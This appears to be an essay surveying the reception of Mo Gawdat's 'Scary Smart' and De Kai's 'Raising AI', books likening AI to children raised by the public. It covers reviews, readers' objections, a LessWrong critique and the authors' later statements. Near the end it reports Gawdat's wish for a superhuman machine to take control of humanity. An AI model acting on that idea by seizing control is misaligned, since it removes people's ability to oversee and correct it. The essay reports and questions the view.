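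Even people who accept the comparison with children disagree about what to do as an AI grows up. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", in which humans guide the AI closely at first and gradually let it make its own decisions, starting in limited areas. Human control over the AI's values would shrink as the AI became more capable, an approach Nibal would probably support. Most alignment research aims to increase human control as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can do more damage if its values turn out to be wrong. Parents can safely let go partly because other adults, the police and the courts can still restrain a grown child who goes wrong, but Gawdat himself says nobody could restrain a superior machine.

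Like Gawdat, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers don't build an AI's behaviour piece by piece as engineers build a bridge. The second chapter of their book is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Gawdat infers that control has passed from the programmers to the people who supply the data, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that nobody has control. As Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they conclude that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. They want the world to stop trying to build it, but Gawdat says that it can't be stopped and relies on love instead.

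## How the books were received

The technical objections to raising AI like a child hardly appear in reviews of the books. Most professional reviewers accepted the comparison and focused on whether the book was clear. The sharper doubts came from an interviewer, ordinary readers and one essay on an AI safety forum.

### Prizes, lists and blurbs

Pan Macmillan advertises *Scary Smart* as ["A Sunday Times Business Book of the Year"](Pan Macmillan), which a hurried shopper could take for first prize.

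 The publisher's description of the audiobook says ["One of The Sunday Times' Business Books of the Year"](), so the newspaper evidently chose several.

 

The endorsements come from the careers writer Emma Gannon, the doctor and food writer Rupy Aujla, and Tim Ash, the author of *Unleash Your Primal Brain*. They can vouch for Gawdat's style, but none of them is known for work on AI.

*Raising AI* received more honours. Porchlight, a bookseller, longlisted it in the innovation and creativity category of its 2025 business book awards. According to Penguin Random House, the Next Big Idea Club chose it as a must-read for June 2025, and J.P. Morgan included it on that year's summer reading list of 16 books. The magazine SUCCESS listed it among its "bestsellers" on 1 August 2025, but gave no sales figures and earns a commission when visitors buy through its site. These lists show that the book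 was recommended, but are little evidence of how many people bought it.

The most impressive supporter of De Kai's book is Geoffrey Hinton. According to Znews' *Hàng tỷ AI đang âm thầm học mọi thao tác*, a Vietnamese article from June 2026, Hinton said that the book makes people think and that he was particularly struck by its argument that humans are handing their autonomy to AI systems. He was praising De Kai's diagnosis, but in his own remedy technology companies would build AI that acts as a mother, with the public as the baby.

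De Kai's publicity has spread more widely than any review. *The Bay Agenda* (2026), the San Francisco radio station KALW's announcement of a talk he gave, repeats the claim that his translator "spawned" Google's. *De Kai* (2026), an interview in Chile's El Dínamo, goes further and says Google Translate is based on his algorithm. Even his harshest reviewer repeats "spawned", although De Kai's own university claims only that his service was a predecessor.

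### What the trade reviewers thought

Kirkus and Foreword review books mainly to help booksellers and librarians decide what to stock. Both liked *Raising AI*. The Kirkus reviewer called it "clear and engaging" and praised its humour, diagrams and examples, but noted that De Kai doesn't dwell on the economics of AI models and the companies behind them. The reviewer mentions this only in passing, but it is a large omission in a book about why feeds behave badly, since companies design feeds to maximise engagement because it makes them money.

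The same reviewer found De Kai's suggestions for improving our AI children detailed and thoughtful, but reminiscent of a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a useless map as large as the territory. The reviewer doesn't develop the comparison, but it could be a problem for De Kai, who told El Dínamo that a person could spend a lifetime writing rules for a translation program by hand and never finish. Instructions for raising an AI may have the same problem if they try to cover everything.

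In Foreword Reviews, Caitlin Cacciatore called De Kai's book a "compelling treatise" and thought he made a strong case for treating AI as a childlike entity worthy of moral and emotional investment. Foreword discloses that the publisher supplied free copies and paid no fee, and that the magazine recommends only books it loves. A favourable review there is therefore less informative than one from a magazine that also publishes negative reviews.

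The Mindplex reviewer chose the book because he loved its title and already thought of AIs as "mind children". He disagrees only with De Kai's statement that today's language models "don't have belief systems". De Kai distinguishes "feeling" AI, which recognises statistical patterns, from "thinking" AI, which reasons with symbols, and puts language models in the first group. The reviewer suspects that human beliefs are mostly feeling too.

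This matters more to the parenting claim than the reviewer suggests. Parents usually hope to give a child convictions as well as good habits. If language models have no beliefs, upbringing can give them only habits, which may be less reliable than convictions in situations nobody prepared the child for. If the reviewer is right, the difference between habits and convictions is smaller than De Kai thinks, and his comparison with children is stronger.

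### Half-convinced

The fullest newspaper response to *Scary Smart* is Rifkind's interview in *The Times*. Rifkind wrote that he now believed "absolutely" in the threat of AI, and he recalled uneasily that he had once put the family's Alexa in the fridge to amuse his children. He was only "half-convinced" by the book as a whole, because he couldn't imagine everybody changing.

Gawdat himself helped persuade Rifkind. Gawdat's son Ali died at 21 after a routine operation for appendicitis went wrong, and Gawdat wrote his first book, on happiness, as a tribute to him. Rifkind's eyes grew damp three or four times as they talked, and he ends the profile by deferring to a man who lost a child "and who now sees children everywhere". The ending is humane, but it leaves Rifkind's own objection unanswered. Gawdat's grief explains why he finds the comparison natural, but it isn't evidence either way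 about how machines learn.

The reviewer for the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) also took the danger seriously. Gawdat imagines AI becoming Einstein and people becoming flies, and asks what will stop Einstein from swatting them. The reviewer calls this a good question and thinks Gawdat's years at Google X make him well placed to address it.

Other reviewers were less patient. *Eyes wide open the best business books lists for 2021* (2021), a round-up by Sydney Business Insights at the University of Sydney Business School, put *Scary Smart* in a category called "Silicon Valley Kool-Aid". It answered the publisher's claim that AI will be a billion times cleverer than the cleverest humans by 2049 with "Just one word – No." It put Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which is also about machines and human values, among the books that make "good and balanced points". The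 one-word reply is enough for the publisher's claim, but Gawdat's argument doesn't depend on the figure.

Academic reviews of either book are harder to find. The Social Science Research Council lists *Raising AI* in an online bibliography, but the entry only reproduces the publisher's description.

### What readers objected to

By 13 February 2026, 3,298 people had rated *Scary Smart* on the book review site Goodreads. Their average rating was 3.8 stars, with about 65% giving it four or five and 9% giving it one or two. These people chose to read a book about saving the world from AI, so their ratings may be higher than the general public's would be.

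Readers fairly consistently complained that Gawdat's book was repetitive and thinly referenced, and several thought its remedy was far too small for the danger. One compared the remedy to batting away a nuclear warhead with a fly swatter. Another objected that Gawdat says nobody truly understands how AI works, yet seems to know the solution, and added that people will "troll" AI whenever they get the chance.

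An admirer who had worked in IT for over 30 years wrote that Gawdat's book made her want to be a better human being, and that she might be the one person who "tips the balance". The idea that one person could do so is the least plausible part of his case, because one person's clicks and posts make almost no difference to a model trained on everybody's.

A reader on StoryGraph, a similar site, objected to Gawdat's argument that AI will have emotions. In the reader's summary, more intelligent beings have a wider range of feelings, a goldfish can't feel hope the way a person can, and so a machine smarter than people will feel things that people can't. "The mathematician in me cries heresy," the reader wrote. The pattern comes from animals whose feelings evolved along with their brains, and it may not hold for a machine that developed differently.

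The same reader took a more useful idea from the book, that an algorithm's objective is like its values and its data is like what a child observes of the surrounding culture. I think this is a better version of the parenting claim than Gawdat's own, because it distinguishes the company, which supplies the values by writing the objective, from the public, which supplies examples of how people behave. The reader still concluded that people should use social media more mindfully, which may improve the examples but doesn't change the objective.

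### The LessWrong review

The most detailed criticism of De Kai appeared in spring 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The reviewer had just taken a course in technical AI safety and, before reading the book, already thought of AI as more like a child than an enemy. The reviewer disputes who the parents are and accuses De Kai of spreading neginformation himself.

The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* takes as its main example De Kai's statement that the heads of big tech companies, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, have "actually begged for regulation". De Kai gives no source. The reviewer replies that Bezos has offered to help the Trump administration cut federal rules. Zuckerberg signed an open letter calling European privacy regulation inconsistent, but the reviewer says Zuckerberg wanted rules that would make it easier for Meta to train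 on users' data.

The reviewer is right that "begged" is too strong, but the rebuttal also omits context. In 2019 Zuckerberg published an article in *The Washington Post* asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Bezos said the same year that it made sense to regulate facial recognition and that Amazon's policy staff were working on it. Both men were lobbying for rules their companies could accept, but they were still asking for regulation. Kirkus reports a more defensible version of De Kai's point, that companies would prefer industry-wide guidelines because responsible controls are unprofitable for a company that adopts them alone.

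The reviewer also objects to De Kai's language about people. De Kai criticises gossip for ostracising groups, then in the next chapter compares AI to neurodivergent people, repeatedly using the outdated term "idiot-savant". The reviewer says De Kai describes such people as "sorely lacking common sense and emotional intelligence" and offers no source beyond what "most folks" agree on. The Mindplex reviewer, who admired the book, mentions the comparison without objecting to it. De Kai's argument doesn't depend on the comparison, but it is an awkward lapse in a book that asks readers to be careful about the example they set.

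The reviewer's broadest charge is that De Kai resembles an absentee parent who blames the neighbourhood for how his child turned out. The reviewer objects that he has a platform and access to the people who build AI, yet tells readers with far less influence that they are the ones failing. This is partly unfair, since De Kai joined Google's short-lived ethics council and wants rules for companies too. But the charge has some support in his epilogue, where he writes that "no amount of legal code can compensate for improper parenting". De Kai has told Znews that his argument has limits and that he is calling for collective action rather than individual effort.

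In the comments, another user complained that both the book and the review criticise fear of AI without answering the arguments for being afraid. The user compared this to telling Native Americans that their fear of European settlers was the problem. The reviewer conceded that the essay didn't deal with those arguments, but replied that the settlers came from outside, whereas people are building AI and can still decide how.

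### What Gawdat says now

On 1 June 2023 Gawdat appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast in The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023). Its title described him as an ex-Google officer who "finally speaks out", although he had already done so in a book 20 months earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the book and the podcast, and the subject became urgent to many more people.

He came back exactly three years later. According to the show notes for The Diary Of A CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he now believes that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, has already arrived, and that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. In September 2026, according to the Greek site Techblog, he predicted that AI agents able to work on long tasks would make the world unrecognisable by the end of 2027. These predictions will be easier to check than a forecast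 for 2049.

The notes also say that the most dangerous thing about AI is "the people in charge of it", and that Gawdat wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control. The first claim fits awkwardly with his earlier message that the reader was the only one who could fix the problem, because if the people in charge are the greatest danger, it is odd to start with everybody else. His wish for a machine to take control follows from his earlier belief that superior minds will be kinder.

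At a press conference in Baku, reported in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI* (2026), Gawdat said that technology was outpacing wisdom, ethics and empathy, and that those who manage existing systems may have little incentive to change them. His advice that day was about raising human children. He said schools should give students one task to do without AI, then a much harder one with any tool they like, then a problem nobody has solved. He also said schools should teach students to deal with others more empathetically.

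He hasn't given up the comparison, though. Pan Macmillan scheduled his next book, *Alive*, for 15 October 2026, according to The Portobello Bookshop's page for it, and he wrote it with an AI character called Trixie. The publisher's description, on Akademibokhandeln's page, calls AI "an infant, mirroring the exact values of the world raising it".

### The same advice from others

De Kai has changed his message less. El Dínamo quotes him as saying, on a visit to Chile in 2016, that everyone carries artificial children in their phones, and that these children watch how people treat one another and then decide which ideas to spread. ChatGPT came out six years later, so he was presumably thinking of feeds and search engines, and his argument still fits those better than it fits chatbots.

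When the book came out, he told the South China Morning Post that he would rather speak of an "AI climate change challenge" than of a race between the United States and China. This comparison is in some ways more accurate than his main one, to parenthood. One person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, and everybody is tempted to leave the cuts to others, whereas a parent who behaves better can expect to see some effect at home. But he chose parenthood because, he writes, having children is what most makes people want to become better versions of themselves, and few people would say the same about cutting their emissions.

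In November 2026 the University of Washington publicised another book called *Raising AI*, by Chirag Shah, a professor at its Information School who had worked on it for five years. The school's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026) puts the comparison in its headline. The comparison doesn't necessarily make the book an appeal to the public, since Aydin and colleagues also compare training a model to raising a child without bringing in the public.

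Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist at City University of New York, made the appeal in a 2023 interview with TIME. He said that AIs, like children, do what their parents do rather than what their parents tell them, so people must behave well online if they want good AIs. Unlike Gawdat, he doesn't think the machines have feelings. He calls them "probability engines", which shows that the advice doesn't depend on any claim about what goes on inside them.

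Rushkoff also said that AIs "don't care what we tell them", which no longer describes chatbots well, because developers train them on written principles. His worry about algorithms that decide who gets a loan, a job or a longer prison sentence is more serious. But a system that judges loan applications would normally learn from a lender's records of past applicants and whether they repaid. If those records reflect unfair decisions, the lender's staff set the bad example, and people being kinder to one another online would not correct it.
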